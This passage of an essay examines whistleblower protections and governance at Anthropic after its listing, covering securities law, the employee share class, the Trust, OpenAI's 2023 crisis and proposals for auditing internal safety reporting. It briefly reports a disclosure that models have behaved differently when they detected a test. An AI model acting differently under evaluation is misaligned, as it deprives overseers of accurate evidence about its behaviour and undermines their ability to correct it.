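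Safety can come under this law because Anthropic made it part of its pitch to investors. In the prospectus, the founders described holding back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards. If an employee knew such a statement was false, she could argue that it deceived shareholders. That argument is fairly ordinary at a listed company, but OpenAI staff had to stretch securities law to make a similar complaint in 2024, when the company was private.

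However, the law protects employees less when a company discloses more of its risks. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. An employee alarmed by either fact has no fraud to report, because the company has already disclosed it.

The listing doesn't protect people who sign open letters either. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing employees who had taken concerns to a newspaper, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects only disclosures to the recipients it lists, and the press isn't one of them.

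The new share structure also gives employees a collective vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for staff other than the founders, which carry no financial rights and vote only on certain limited matters. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Mowshowitz reads this structure as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Before the listing, a large majority of investors could end the Trust, according to Fortune.

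This looks like a more orderly version of what happened at OpenAI in 2023. If the Trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, staff would again have a say in who prevailed, this time by voting. That might make the company more stable, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks the founders are wrong about a model, since her vote counts against the Trust only when she agrees with the founders.

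Outsiders have little power to defend the Trust. Sharma notes that shareholders can enforce its terms in court only if they have held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year. At Anthropic's current valuation, that stake is worth tens of billions of dollars.

The listing could increase or reduce the pressure. A missed release date can now cut the company's value by billions of dollars in a morning, and critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test its commitment to safety. But employees who can sell their vested shares have less to lose by quitting or signing an open letter.

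### Are special structures insufficient?

The "Right to Warn" signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. Events at OpenAI in 2023 strongly support that doubt. The board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, a duty to the company's mission rather than to investors, and a reason to act, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days. The signatories blamed the companies' incentives, but OpenAI's employees shared those incentives at the time.

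Still, that was one board, and it handled its case badly. Anthropic's management held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, at some cost in revenue, so a company can restrain itself without a public campaign. But nobody has reported that an employee's complaint contributed to that decision, or that one has led the board of any frontier AI company to stop a release.

An internal channel also lets the tester attach her logs and name the model, which she can't do in an open letter. If she is right, the people who read the logs can fix the safeguards before anyone outside the company gets to try them. *Call on AI Companies* argues that companies without a channel that staff trust miss the chance to deal with problems early.

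She may also be wrong, perhaps because she tested a version of the model from before the engineers installed the final safeguards. A colleague could spot this in ten minutes. If she and 20 others publish a letter first, they will have to retract it, and readers will be slower to believe the next letter from that company. But if the concern stays inside the company, a manager can call a correct finding a mistake, and nobody outside will be able to check. A manager can also just not answer, as Turner's unanswered proposal at Google shows.

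The high proportion of internal whistleblowers in retaliation cases doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier. AIWI suggests that it may be, citing research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers make up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. But according to the Ethics Resource Center, about 97% of people who report misconduct do so internally, at least at first. If retaliation were equally likely whichever route people took, we would expect nearly all the victims to be internal reporters.

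AIWI's other warning is better supported. An American company's promise not to retaliate usually gives staff no right they can enforce in court, unless the company explicitly says it does. The tester should find out whether a law covers her report before she relies on the policy.

### What outsiders would need to see

None of the six companies in AIWI's comparison discloses what happens to internal reports. Campaigners have so far mostly asked companies to publish their policies, which would let staff and outsiders find flaws like the ones above but wouldn't show whether anyone reads the reports.

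A company could publish each year how many safety concerns it received, how many reached a director, how long people waited for an answer, and how many releases it changed or delayed as a result. It could do this without describing any of the concerns. But if one company receives 40 reports and another receives two, the second may have safer models, or its staff may not trust the hotline. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company would help to tell which.

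Outsiders would also need to know about cases where executives went ahead anyway. Sharma proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to record their name and reasons before the release. An independent reviewer with access to those records and the original reports could check whether the directors had received the same facts the tester sent.

The reviewer could also test the channel directly, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails. With the board's permission, a researcher would submit an invented but realistic report, for instance that a model's safeguards fail one time in 20 and that the published results omit this. The reviewer would then check how many days the report took to reach a director and whether it still included the failure rate.
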